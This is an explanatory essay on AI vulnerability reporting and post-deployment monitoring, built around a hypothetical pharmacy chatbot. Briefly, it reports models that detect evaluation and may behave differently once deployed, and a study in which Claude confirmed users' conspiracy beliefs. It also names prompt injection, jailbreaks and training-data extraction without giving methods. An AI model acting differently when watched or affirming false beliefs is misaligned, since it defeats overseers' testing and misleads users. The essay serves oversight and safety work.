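# Why AI developers are expected to monitor deployed systems as well as accept vulnerability reports

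## Malfunctions, vulnerabilities and how developers learn of them

The organisation that builds an AI system, its *developer*, can usually change it after release, so it needs ways to learn when something has gone wrong. One is a *vulnerability reporting channel*, a published route, often a web form or an email address, for outsiders to tell the developer about a weakness, sometimes with payment or legal protection. Another is *post-deployment monitoring*, the continuing collection and analysis of data about a released system to find failures, misuse and unexpected effects. Policymakers increasingly expect developers to do both, because of the kinds of fault that AI systems have and who is in a position to see them.

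A hypothetical pharmacy chain uses another company's model in a chatbot that answers customers' health questions, which makes the chain the *deployer*. The chatbot has two faults. The first is that one unusual sequence of instructions makes it show parts of other customers' conversations, including their prescriptions. The second is that since last week's update, about one medical answer in ten thousand has been wrong where the older version would have been right. For example, it might give an adult's dose for a child, in prose as fluent as the rest of its answers.

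### The terms

The leaking prompt is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger, whether or not it has yet caused harm. The term comes from computer security, where CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines it in its reference page *Vulnerability* as a set of conditions that lets a person violate a security policy, written or unwritten. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes a narrower definition from CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, under which the weakness must be exploitable and must damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The leak easily meets CVE's definition, but the dosage error does not seem to, because nobody is attacking anything, no data escapes and the service stays up.

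That second fault is a *malfunction*, meaning behaviour in ordinary use that departs from what the developer intended, with or without an attacker. The closest precedent is in medicine. US rules on medical device surveillance, published in the eCFR, define a device failure as any departure from the device's specifications or intended use. UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* counts every claim on the label as a specification. It treats a malfunction as reportable if a recurrence would carry more than a remote chance of death or serious injury, even if nobody has been harmed yet. This standard is harder to apply to a chatbot, because no label gives the right answer to every question a user might ask. Cattell and colleagues want developers to write down a model's intent and scope in advance, which would provide at least some basis for judging whether it has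 malfunctioned.

They also proposed a broader term, *flaw*, for any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope, because many reports of bias did not fit the security definition. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the design for a shared reporting form, keeps the term but ties it to policy. Its definition is nearly the same as CERT/CC's but adds safety and "other undesirable effects" to security. Both of the chatbot's faults are flaws under either definition.

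An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The OECD's definition, set out in *Name it to tame it*, covers events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure. Under this definition, a malfunction can cause an incident but is not itself one. If an AI system tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine and the child swallows it, that is an incident. If a pharmacist sees the dose on the parent's phone and stops the sale, it is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

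These terms are not used consistently. The OECD uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harms" as well as harms, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) added the category of "issue" for warnings that an incident is likely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled both where the border between incident and near miss lies and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, which is the main question for the dosage error.

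Either fault can be a malfunction or a vulnerability, depending on the circumstances. A customer who pastes in some garbled text and triggers the leak by accident has met a malfunction, since no attacker is involved. If a prankster works out which phrasing produces the wrong dose and shares it on a parents' forum, that malfunction becomes a vulnerability as well. The more useful difference is how much a developer can learn from one observation. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, since everybody expects some misses, while a repeatable method for getting past it is very useful. The prompt that triggers the leak is a repeatable method of this kind. A single wrong dose looks like one of the mistakes such systems always make, and only a count would show that the update had made things worse. They allow that some errors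 are unacceptable even once, and a wrong dose for a child may well be one, but somebody still has to recognise it.

### Four routes to the developer

News of either fault can reach the developer in four ways.

| Route | Who acts | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The developer's staff and outside testers it invites | Answers to the questions they thought to ask | Before any customer meets the fault |
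| The developer's own monitoring | The developer, sometimes with the deployer's help | Inputs, outputs and system records across many customers | From the first hours of use, if someone looks |
| Reports from outsiders | Researchers, customers, the deployer's staff | Their own sessions and what came of them | Once someone notices, suspects a fault and finds where to send it |
| News of harm | Injured people, journalists, police, courts | Consequences, often without the cause | After the harm |

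Developers test AI systems before deploying them, but tests miss some problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, explains why. Controlled test settings leave out most of the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

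A test of 1,000 medical questions would probably miss the dosage error. If the error occurs at random in one answer out of 10,000, the chance that it never appears in the test is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, testers would need about 30,000 questions resembling those that customers ask, and someone competent to check every answer. Finding the leaking prompt depends instead on someone thinking to try it, which a skilled tester might do in an afternoon or nobody might do for a year.

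Monitoring begins where the tests stop. Rao and colleagues define it broadly, as any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial working operation, and sort it into six categories. Two of them fit the chatbot: "functionality" monitoring, which checks that the system still works as intended, and "security" monitoring, which looks for openings to attack and misuse. (The others concern infrastructure, people's dealings with the system, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects.)

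Unlike a customer, the developer can look across everyone's conversations at once. If the chatbot gives 200,000 medical answers a day, about twenty are newly wrong each day, and hardly any customer will see more than one. The developer can compare the week before the update with the week after it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends a change log for every model version for much the same reason, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced a problem.

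The records don't show which answers were wrong, though, and they cover only the developer's own systems, so they don't show what the parent did next. AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on other software and services, present the same difficulty. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the company running them may not be able to see their downstream effects. The records do sometimes contain signs of trouble. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI that acts in the physical world, recommends logging near misses, repeated retries and human corrections, because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is seriously harmed. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be the parent asking the same question three times, or replying that the answer can't be right.

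Software makers have "no monopoly on the ability to discover vulnerabilities" in their products, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Longpre and colleagues make the same point about AI developers, especially where people use a system in settings its developer did not anticipate. Outsiders are independent of the developer and have knowledge it lacks. A pharmacist, for example, can recognize a wrong dose in a system's answer. But she cannot know how often the system makes that error, and she may not know that the developer wants to hear about it. Even specialists can be unsure where to send a report. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities? Unclear still."

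News of harm comes last, and it covers some kinds of harm more than others. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that incident databases built from news stories over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic or diffuse ones. Newspapers would report a leak of prescriptions, but they might never report twenty wrong doses a day if the cases were scattered across a country and each looked like a parent's own mistake.

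The *time to detection* is the time from the start of a failure until the developer knows of it. The leaking prompt could exist for months without hurting anyone if nobody finds it. A long delay matters more for the dosage error, because it puts people at risk every day from the moment the update goes out. The case for monitoring therefore relies heavily on faults of that kind.

In practice, monitoring and vulnerability reporting overlap. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, whose text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples of "post-market monitoring" that include user feedback, reporting channels and bug bounties (payments for finding faults) as well as logging inputs and outputs. A company that wants as much information as possible has good reason to combine these sources. But anyone asking who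 noticed a fault first needs a narrower definition of monitoring that covers only the developer's own checks.

### What "reporting" and "monitoring" can mean

People use "reporting" for three separate acts. A researcher who finds the leaking prompt may write to the developer. If real customers' data has escaped, the developer may have to send an authority an *incident report*, a structured account of what happened. The law sets thresholds for which incidents are serious enough to require one. Someone may also publish the fault, which informs customers, attackers and rival developers at the same time.

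In *coordinated disclosure*, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes it, the finder of a vulnerability privately tells the maker and suggests a timetable. The two then negotiate when to go public, sometimes through a third party. CERT/CC's *why this guide* describes the finder repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

The researcher's message can tell the developer something it did not know. A developer that files an incident report already knows about the problem, so the report mostly benefits others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a system for reporting adverse events can reveal harms that regulators never thought to specify. Publication may be how a second developer learns that its own chatbot leaks in the same way, since Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of a report do not pass it on by default.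 The regulator can also learn of an incident before the developer does, because signatories to the EU code tell users and other companies how to report serious incidents either to the developer or directly to the regulator.

"Monitoring" can mean watching what an AI system does or watching what people do with it. Sidhu and colleagues looked for each kind separately in the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Seven explicitly described monitoring users and six explicitly described monitoring outputs, while the other five were vague about outputs. The documents may understate what the companies do internally. Anthropic's Clio, a tool that groups chat transcripts into clusters, is an example of monitoring users. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes its aim as finding "unknown unknowns" in how people use the company's model.

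One log can serve both purposes. Suppose each line records the account, time, model version, question and answer. A developer who sorts the log by account may find one person trying hundreds of variants of the leaking prompt. Sorting by model version and checking the answers may reveal the dosage error. The privacy risk is much the same either way, because the developer is keeping people's medical questions, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities even from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

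### Two traditions

Vulnerability reporting developed in software security, where Cattell and colleagues count some thirty years of practice; the CVE catalogue dates from 1999. Monitoring after release comes from medicine and engineering. Mengesha and colleagues cite drug safety, aviation and nuclear power as fields that systematic incident tracking has made safer, and software engineers routinely monitored their systems well before the current generation of AI. Security researchers look for demonstrable faults that an adversary could exploit, whereas drug safety researchers study products that work for most people and look for harms that may appear only in statistics.

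In 2023 governments began asking AI developers to monitor their deployed systems and to accept vulnerability reports from outsiders. Whether developers need to do both depends on which faults they would learn of only from outsiders' reports and which only from their own records.

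## How vulnerability reporting works and what it leaves out

Most AI developers that take reports from outsiders have borrowed their procedure from software security. CERT/CC divides it into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. The procedure works fairly well for the pharmacy chatbot's leaking prompt but badly for the dosage error, largely because of what each phase requires of the person reporting.

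### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a security researcher is trying odd inputs on the chatbot, and one of them brings up a stranger's prescription. She has to reproduce the fault before she reports it, so she records the exact input, the time and the output. She would also record the model's version, but Cattell and colleagues point out that users of AI services usually can't see it, and that outsiders can't reproduce the fault once the developer has changed the model.

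Next she needs to know where to send her report. The pharmacy chain runs the chatbot, another company built the model, and either could have caused the leak. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. They want companies that build on someone else's model either to pass reports along or to say whose model it is. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on outside testing, Longpre said that people who find a flaw in an AI system now tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post it on social media so that nobody else publishes it first.

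Reporting forms vary widely in how much they ask for. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and counted 7 fields on OpenAI's security form and 53 on the form run by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI. Short forms deter fewer people but give the recipient less information. Developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model, the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product). Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name.

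After reporting a vulnerability, a researcher waits for the company to respond. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 65% of the policies that mention AI commit to response times, compared with 31% of those that don't. Piao and colleagues also describe a group of researchers who told several companies that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead their language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the fault at the time.

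Whoever picks up the report has to *triage* it, which means checking that the prompt does what the reporter says, judging how serious the problem is and deciding which other work it should come before. CERT/CC warns that every organisation receiving a report may have to repeat the checking. The queues may well get longer. CPO Magazine, covering government guidance on disclosure programmes in 2026, describes organisations preparing for attackers who use AI tools to find vulnerabilities at "machine speed", and considering major changes to how they handle reports.

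When a chatbot leaks one customer's data to another, engineers can usually make an ordinary repair by finding where it can reach records it shouldn't and blocking that access. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users could briefly see other users' chat histories. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) classes this fault with traditional software vulnerabilities.

Researchers who report a vulnerability often wait a fixed period before publishing it. When Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output parts of its training data, they told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days and then published. The deadline gives a company a reason to fix the flaw quickly, since the details will come out whether or not it has.

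A published software vulnerability normally gets a number in the CVE catalogue. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, each within its own field, and MITRE settles disputes. Shared lists of products and types of weakness, along with a severity score, let a hospital's IT staff check whether they run the affected product and how serious the flaw is. AI services fit this system poorly. Cattell and colleagues note that faults in online services rarely receive numbers. When researchers got past the security firm Cylance's AI malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it received no CVE number. Software components fit the system better, and several vulnerabilities in LangChain, a toolkit for building on language models, have numbers.

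### Payment and legal protection

Longpre says Google paid $12 million in bug bounties in one year, though that figure covers all its software. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, four paid less, and nine paid more than for most conventional vulnerabilities of similar severity. Even so, the top AI reward never exceeded the top conventional one.

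A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules. Researchers want one because much safety research involves "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which terms of service may forbid (Longpre and Appel, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, 2025). A developer can also close a researcher's account, so the proposals that Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes would cover account bans as well as lawsuits. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67% of the policies that mention AI have a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the rest. These clauses typically protect testing that the rules allow, so someone studying flaws that the programme excludes may still be taking a risk.

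### What changes when the product is a model

A conventional exploit usually works every time or not at all, but a model can answer the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose in one of every fifty answers to a question about a child's medicine. An employee who asks the question ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only correct answers, and would need to ask it about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error. Meta excludes faults that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and four other companies in the sample exclude some AI faults on similar grounds. Longpre and Appel therefore ask finders to state how often the bad output appears. Cattell and colleagues would also let a developer reject a report whose examples give a skewed picture of the model.

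Many of the faults people care about are not security faults, and programmes often exclude them. Piao and colleagues counted how many policies explicitly accept or reject each kind:

| Kind of fault | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions that redirect a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
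| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The leak belongs in the top row. The dosage error would probably count as a hallucination, and only one of the seven policies that mention hallucinations accepts reports of them. The companies give reasons for their exclusions. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. Amazon considers some of these problems matters of responsible use with no clear security impact. OpenAI excludes them from its bounty because it can't fix them directly, but accepts them through a separate, unpaid route.

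It is hard to set a bounty for a wrong answer when the company expects some wrong answers. Still, discrimination, toxicity and misinformation account for 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample, while only 5% of companies accept reports about them. They acknowledge that news coverage may inflate the 41%, because misinformation attracts attention. They recommend separate safety reporting and monitoring of how people use the product, rather than extending bounties to cover these problems.

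AI vulnerabilities are also harder to fix. Schuett and colleagues observe that it is often unclear how to patch those specific to AI, such as a model leaking its training data. A model's behaviour comes from its training, so a programmer cannot simply correct a faulty line of code. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a competition to protect image classifiers against subtle, deceptive noise. The winning entry's accuracy dropped from 79% to 62%, and attacks still worked more than half the time. The paper also reports that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but did not fix it, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. These examples are old, and developers can now often add a filter instead of retraining the model, but a rephrased prompt may get past it. Cattell and colleagues advise rechecking every accepted report periodically, since a later version of the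 model can bring back an old fault.

This undermines the reasoning behind the publication deadline. If there is still no patch after 90 days, publishing gives attackers a working method, and Schuett and colleagues warn that this could do harm. At a minimum, they want developers to accept such reports, respond promptly where possible and protect the people who send them. Lohn and Hoffman focus on the model's users, arguing that they need to know about a flaw the developer can't repair so they can reduce the risk themselves, perhaps by switching a feature off. When they wrote, attacks on machine learning seldom worked well outside the laboratory, so publishing the method looked less dangerous than it probably does now. Telling the pharmacy chain about an unfixed leak while withholding the prompt would partly address both concerns.

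One flaw may also affect several developers. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable", because a trick that works on one model often works on similar ones. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls such jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". For now the finder does most of the coordinating, since recipients seldom pass reports on. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

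### Proposals for a wider channel

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, proposes three remedies. People who find flaws would file a standard report giving the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. Developers would accept reports of safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security ones, allow anonymous reports and offer a safe harbour. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, from data suppliers to app makers, and set the delay before public disclosure.

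A year earlier, Cattell and colleagues had focused on who decides whether a report is right. When a software company rejects a report, the finder's only recourse is to go public. That is a poor way to settle a dispute about bias, because the company may be dismissing a real problem or the finder may have picked unrepresentative examples. Cattell and colleagues want every developer to publish a statement of intent and scope, and they would judge each report against it. A finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data from the developer. A use that the developer had not planned for would also come into scope if enough people adopted it, so the developer of the pharmacy's model couldn't dismiss the dosage error by saying that it never intended the model for medicine.

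The two plans deal with different failures. A coordination centre can get the dosage report to the right companies but can't make them accept it. A panel would help when they refuse. But the panel depends on a document that the developer writes, and if it is thin, people reporting flaws have little to appeal to. Cattell and colleagues call the documentation for one of Mistral's models too sparse for their process. They planned a trial for the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, and Longpre and colleagues report that it went ahead, with independent adjudicators settling disputes. This suggests that the procedure can work at an event, but not that a company would let outsiders overrule it.

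Developers have partly adopted vulnerability reporting for AI. As of August 2025, Piao and colleagues classed nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, as active supporters of AI reports. Microsoft publishes a severity scale for AI vulnerabilities. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, covers three of them in its AI bounty, and directs complaints about content elsewhere. Anthropic asks for reports on "model safety concerns", but Longpre and colleagues describe its paid programme for these reports as invitation-only. The travel site Skyscanner supplies a sample query for testing its AI for bias.

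In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released the standard form as a public demo called FLARE-AI. It has up to thirty fields, six of them required, and produces one report that the finder can address to many recipients. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. One possible recipient is CERT/CC's parent institute, which can coordinate disclosure and repairs among the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. This arrangement is probably the closest yet to the proposed centre. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up the response.

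### Faults that reports tend to miss

Even a much wider reporting channel would collect only problems that somebody had noticed, and researchers tend to look for those that could earn them money or a publication. Piao and colleagues found that a quarter of the AI security papers they sampled from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 were about ways of copying models or reconstructing their training data. Model theft and deceptive inputs made up less than 10% of publicly reported incidents, although some thefts may go unnoticed. Bounty hunters also have little reason to test ordinary uses repeatedly, such as by asking a pharmacy chatbot about children's paracetamol several hundred times.

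The parents who do ask about a dose aren't testing the system. They would notice a wrong answer only if they already knew the right dose, and only some of those who noticed would report it. A determined outsider could look for the error, but she would need to ask as many questions as a pre-release tester would, and the terms of service may forbid automated queries.

Gradual faults are even harder to find, because finding one requires comparing current answers with earlier ones. If a model's answers about medicines have become slightly worse with each of the last five updates, a customer sees only the current version. A researcher can't make the comparison either, unless she happened to save answers to the same questions months ago.

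Some faults do not show up in any single conversation. If the chatbot advised women to see a doctor less often than men with the same symptoms, each answer might be defensible by itself. Outsiders can sometimes detect such faults by building their own sample. Longpre and colleagues cite an independent audit, published in 2026, that looked for gender and racial bias in LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. Its findings complemented the company's own. But outsiders generally can't sample other people's conversations with a private chatbot, so they have to guess what customers ask and how they phrase it.

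### What outsiders do better than a developer's staff

A researcher who guesses which prompts might cause a leak can find one before anyone exploits it. A developer's logs contain only what people have already typed, so a leak won't appear in them until someone has tried the prompt that causes it, and the first person to do so may be a thief.

An outsider may also try things that would not occur to the developer's staff. Cattell and colleagues mention Marines who fooled an AI security camera with a cardboard box and a tree disguise, neither of which takes any knowledge of machine learning. It also helps to have a variety of testers. Longpre estimates that general-purpose AI systems reach about a billion users in tens of languages, and doubts that the companies' testing teams include a fluent speaker of each. Outsiders need not be sympathetic to the company. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's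 training data, for example, worked for one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Independent scrutiny matters most when the findings could embarrass the company. Investigative journalists uncovered racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. A company chooses what its own monitoring measures, and the people making that choice may have commercial reasons not to compare error rates between groups of patients. If nobody there makes that comparison, a difference can persist for years without appearing in any internal report.

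Companies don't always repair the faults that people find. OpenAI knew about the GPT-3 bug and decided that the repair wasn't worth the money, which may have been reasonable, but outsiders had no say in it. A finder who can publish has some leverage. Longpre and colleagues cite research on conventional software in which disclosure by third parties led companies to release patches much faster. That leverage is weaker with AI services. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that companies occasionally reject a report and then quietly fix the problem. If the model is hosted, the finder may then be unable to prove that the fault existed. Finders therefore have good reason to keep dated transcripts and to send a copy of the report to a third party such as CERT/CC.

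## The argument for finding malfunctions before users do

A developer that relies on reports hears about a malfunction only after somebody else has met it, recognised it and written in. The case for looking as well runs like this:

1. Tests before release miss some failures.
2. The harm from a failure grows with the number of people who meet it, until the developer corrects it.
3. Reports arrive only after someone has met the fault and recognised it.
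4. The developer can see patterns that no single user can see.
5. So the developer should look for failures itself.

Because monitoring tracks real use, some customer will already have received a wrong dose by the time the pharmacy chatbot's developer can detect the dosage error. The developer can still hope to notice the error before customers realise what is happening, and well before enough of them complain to reveal it.

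### Where the argument comes from

A post by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, draws this conclusion for AI. They had gathered what they could find on incident reporting and knew of no major AI lab with a policy on it. They recommended that labs report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other, and added that "labs should try to notice incidents" too, by testing models for undesired behaviour and by monitoring both the outputs and what people do with them. The addition makes sense because a lab can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, but the post was written quickly and covers the point only briefly.

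Their footnote gives the reasoning by quoting *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper from DeepMind. Shevlane and colleagues explain that nobody can fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complex setting, because users may find new applications for it or new ways of prompting it, and it may interact with other AI agents. They wanted developers to monitor inputs and outputs directly and also to have systems for incident reporting.

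Engineers who run large online services were already monitoring them. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter on how its engineers keep services running, gives several reasons to do so, including getting alerts about conditions that need attention and comparing a system's behaviour before and after a change. That comparison is the one that could expose the dosage error, although a fluent but wrong answer is much harder to detect than a server that has stopped responding.

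Policy researchers often start from the limits of testing but recommend different remedies. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that testing and monitoring have to continue after release because a system's performance may change in a new context, or when someone connects it to a web browser or another AI system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, but it recommends adverse event reporting. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also recommend such reporting in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, and describe it as passive surveillance, in which an authority collects what companies and users send in. The limits of testing therefore aren't enough to show that developers should look for malfunctions themselves. That depends on how quickly reports come in and what they leave out.

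### Could better tests do the job?

It is difficult to catch rare failures by testing more, because deployed models answer far more queries than tests contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing one. Over 10 million real queries, at least one such answer is practically certain.

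Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They estimate the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, which can be tiny without being zero, instead of recording only whether it did. If *n* queries have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Most of that risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. After a suitable transformation, the highest probabilities in a sample fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger samples.

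Forecasting risk from a smaller number of queries works fairly well. For misuse, 86% of forecasts based on 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries. A developer could use such a forecast to recognize that a release is too risky, or to fix a problem before anyone encounters it.

But a factor of ten is the difference between 100 failures a day and 1,000. The method also requires test queries that resemble real ones. Data from a small trial release can help with that, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't account for changes over time. Somebody also has to specify the bad behaviour first. Jones and colleagues could forecast instructions for making chlorine gas because they knew to look for them. A tester who has never thought about children's doses can't forecast how often the model will get them wrong. Better tests are valuable because they reduce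 the number of failures that reach users, but they don't tell the developer about the ones that remain.

### How many failures it takes

A simple model helps to compare the ways of finding out:

harm before correction = failures per day × harm per failure × (days to detection + days to fix)

Testing reduces the number of failures per day. Monitoring and reporting both reduce the number of days before a fault is detected, and which one detects it sooner may depend on the fault.

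Suppose each failure leads to a usable report with probability *q*, and the developer needs *k* usable reports before the fault stands out from ordinary complaints. On average, one usable report arrives for every 1/*q* failures, so the developer should expect about *k*/*q* failures before it notices the fault.

In a hypothetical service that handles 10 million conversations a day, a fault that affects one in 10,000 of them causes 1,000 failures a day. If users notice 10% of the failures and report 1% of those they notice, and half of the reports reach the right team, then *q*, the chance that a failure leads to a usable report, is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.0005. On average, the first usable report takes about 2,000 failures, or two days, and twenty take 40,000 failures, or 40 days. There is a 37% chance that no usable report arrives in the first two days, and a 5% chance that none arrives in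 the first six.

A more obvious fault gives a very different result. Suppose the same service sometimes answers in a language the user doesn't speak. Everyone notices, 5% of them complain, and 80% of the complaints reach the right team because they are easy to understand, so *q* is 0.04.

| Illustrative fault | Failures per day | *q* | First usable report | Twenty usable reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
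| Subtle error, large service | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 2 days | 40 days |
| Subtle error, pharmacy chatbot | 20 | 0.0005 | 100 days | 5½ years |
| Wrong language, large service | 1,000 | 0.04 | 36 minutes | 12 hours |

The number of failures before detection doesn't depend on how busy the service is. At a *q* of 0.0005, about 40,000 people get a wrong answer before the twentieth usable report, and a busier service reaches that number sooner. At twenty wrong doses a day, the pharmacy chatbot would take about five and a half years to reach it, and the developer would probably replace the model before then. Small deployers will therefore have trouble learning of subtle faults from their own customers.

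Users notice the wrong-language fault sooner than any monitoring team that checks its figures once a day. Relying on users also costs less, because they already read the answers and often know the subject, and the developer doesn't have to pay staff to read samples of private conversations or investigate false alarms. If every malfunction were like this one, an email address and someone to read the messages might be enough.

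Relying on users to find malfunctions saves the developer money, but users suffer the failures before they can report them, and the developer's budget doesn't include that harm. It can range from a nuisance, such as five hundred answers in the wrong language, to a catastrophe, such as forty thousand wrong doses.

Early detection also helps less when a repair is slow. If monitoring finds the subtle error on the large service in one day and the developer can restore the previous version in two, about 3,000 people get a wrong answer, compared with 42,000 if the developer waits for twenty reports. If the repair takes 100 days, the figures are 101,000 and 140,000. That is still 39,000 fewer people, but only a 28% reduction. The developer might then do more good by preparing a way to switch the feature off.

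The model uses one average for the harm per failure, although a single fatal dose may outweigh thousands of harmless slips. It also assumes that users never talk to each other, but thousands of people can learn what to look for from one widely shared complaint, and *q* may rise within hours.

### How often users notice and complain

The 10% and the 1% in the example are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured *q* for a chatbot directly. There is some evidence on how often people give feedback at all. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside it, and the developers clicked one on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

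Most of those turns presumably went fine, so 0.6% is not an estimate of *q*. But Nam and colleagues also had a language model check users' next messages for satisfaction or annoyance, and it rated about 7% of all turns as negative. Even if every click had come from an annoyed user, fewer than one in ten of the turns rated negative would have received one. In total, the model found satisfaction or annoyance on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as received a click. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model's label three times out of four.

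Reading the logs in this way is a form of monitoring, and it finds complaints that users express but never report. It misses malfunctions that users have no complaint about. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be happy with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

Feedback rates vary widely with the setting. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), a study of an older research chatbot, reports at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 19% of conversations, compared with 2% for Google's coding assistant. People trying out an experimental chatbot may be more willing to rate it than engineers with work to finish. Most of the chatbot's thumbs-downs were for replies that were nonsensical or off topic, which users can recognize without knowing the right answer.

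For some faults, user feedback is even misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or take actions they wouldn't endorse. In some, for example, Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the problematic ones received a higher share of thumbs-up than the rest.

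Most users who acted on such beliefs, by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, still held them afterwards. A developer counting complaints would have concluded that these conversations were going well. By contrast, people who sent a message Claude had written for them sometimes regretted it at once and told Claude. Most of the findings concern the potential for harm. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who changed their mind a week later. Still, they had to search a very large number of conversations to find the pattern at all.

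### What medicine found

Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for much longer. As Gailmard and colleagues recount, the United States has since 1938 required evidence that a drug is safe before it goes on sale, a rule adopted after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people. Since 1962 it has also required manufacturers to report adverse reactions. Doctors, nurses and patients can report them too, usually voluntarily.

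To find out how much such reporting misses, researchers search intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then check how many reached the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was lower but still 85%.

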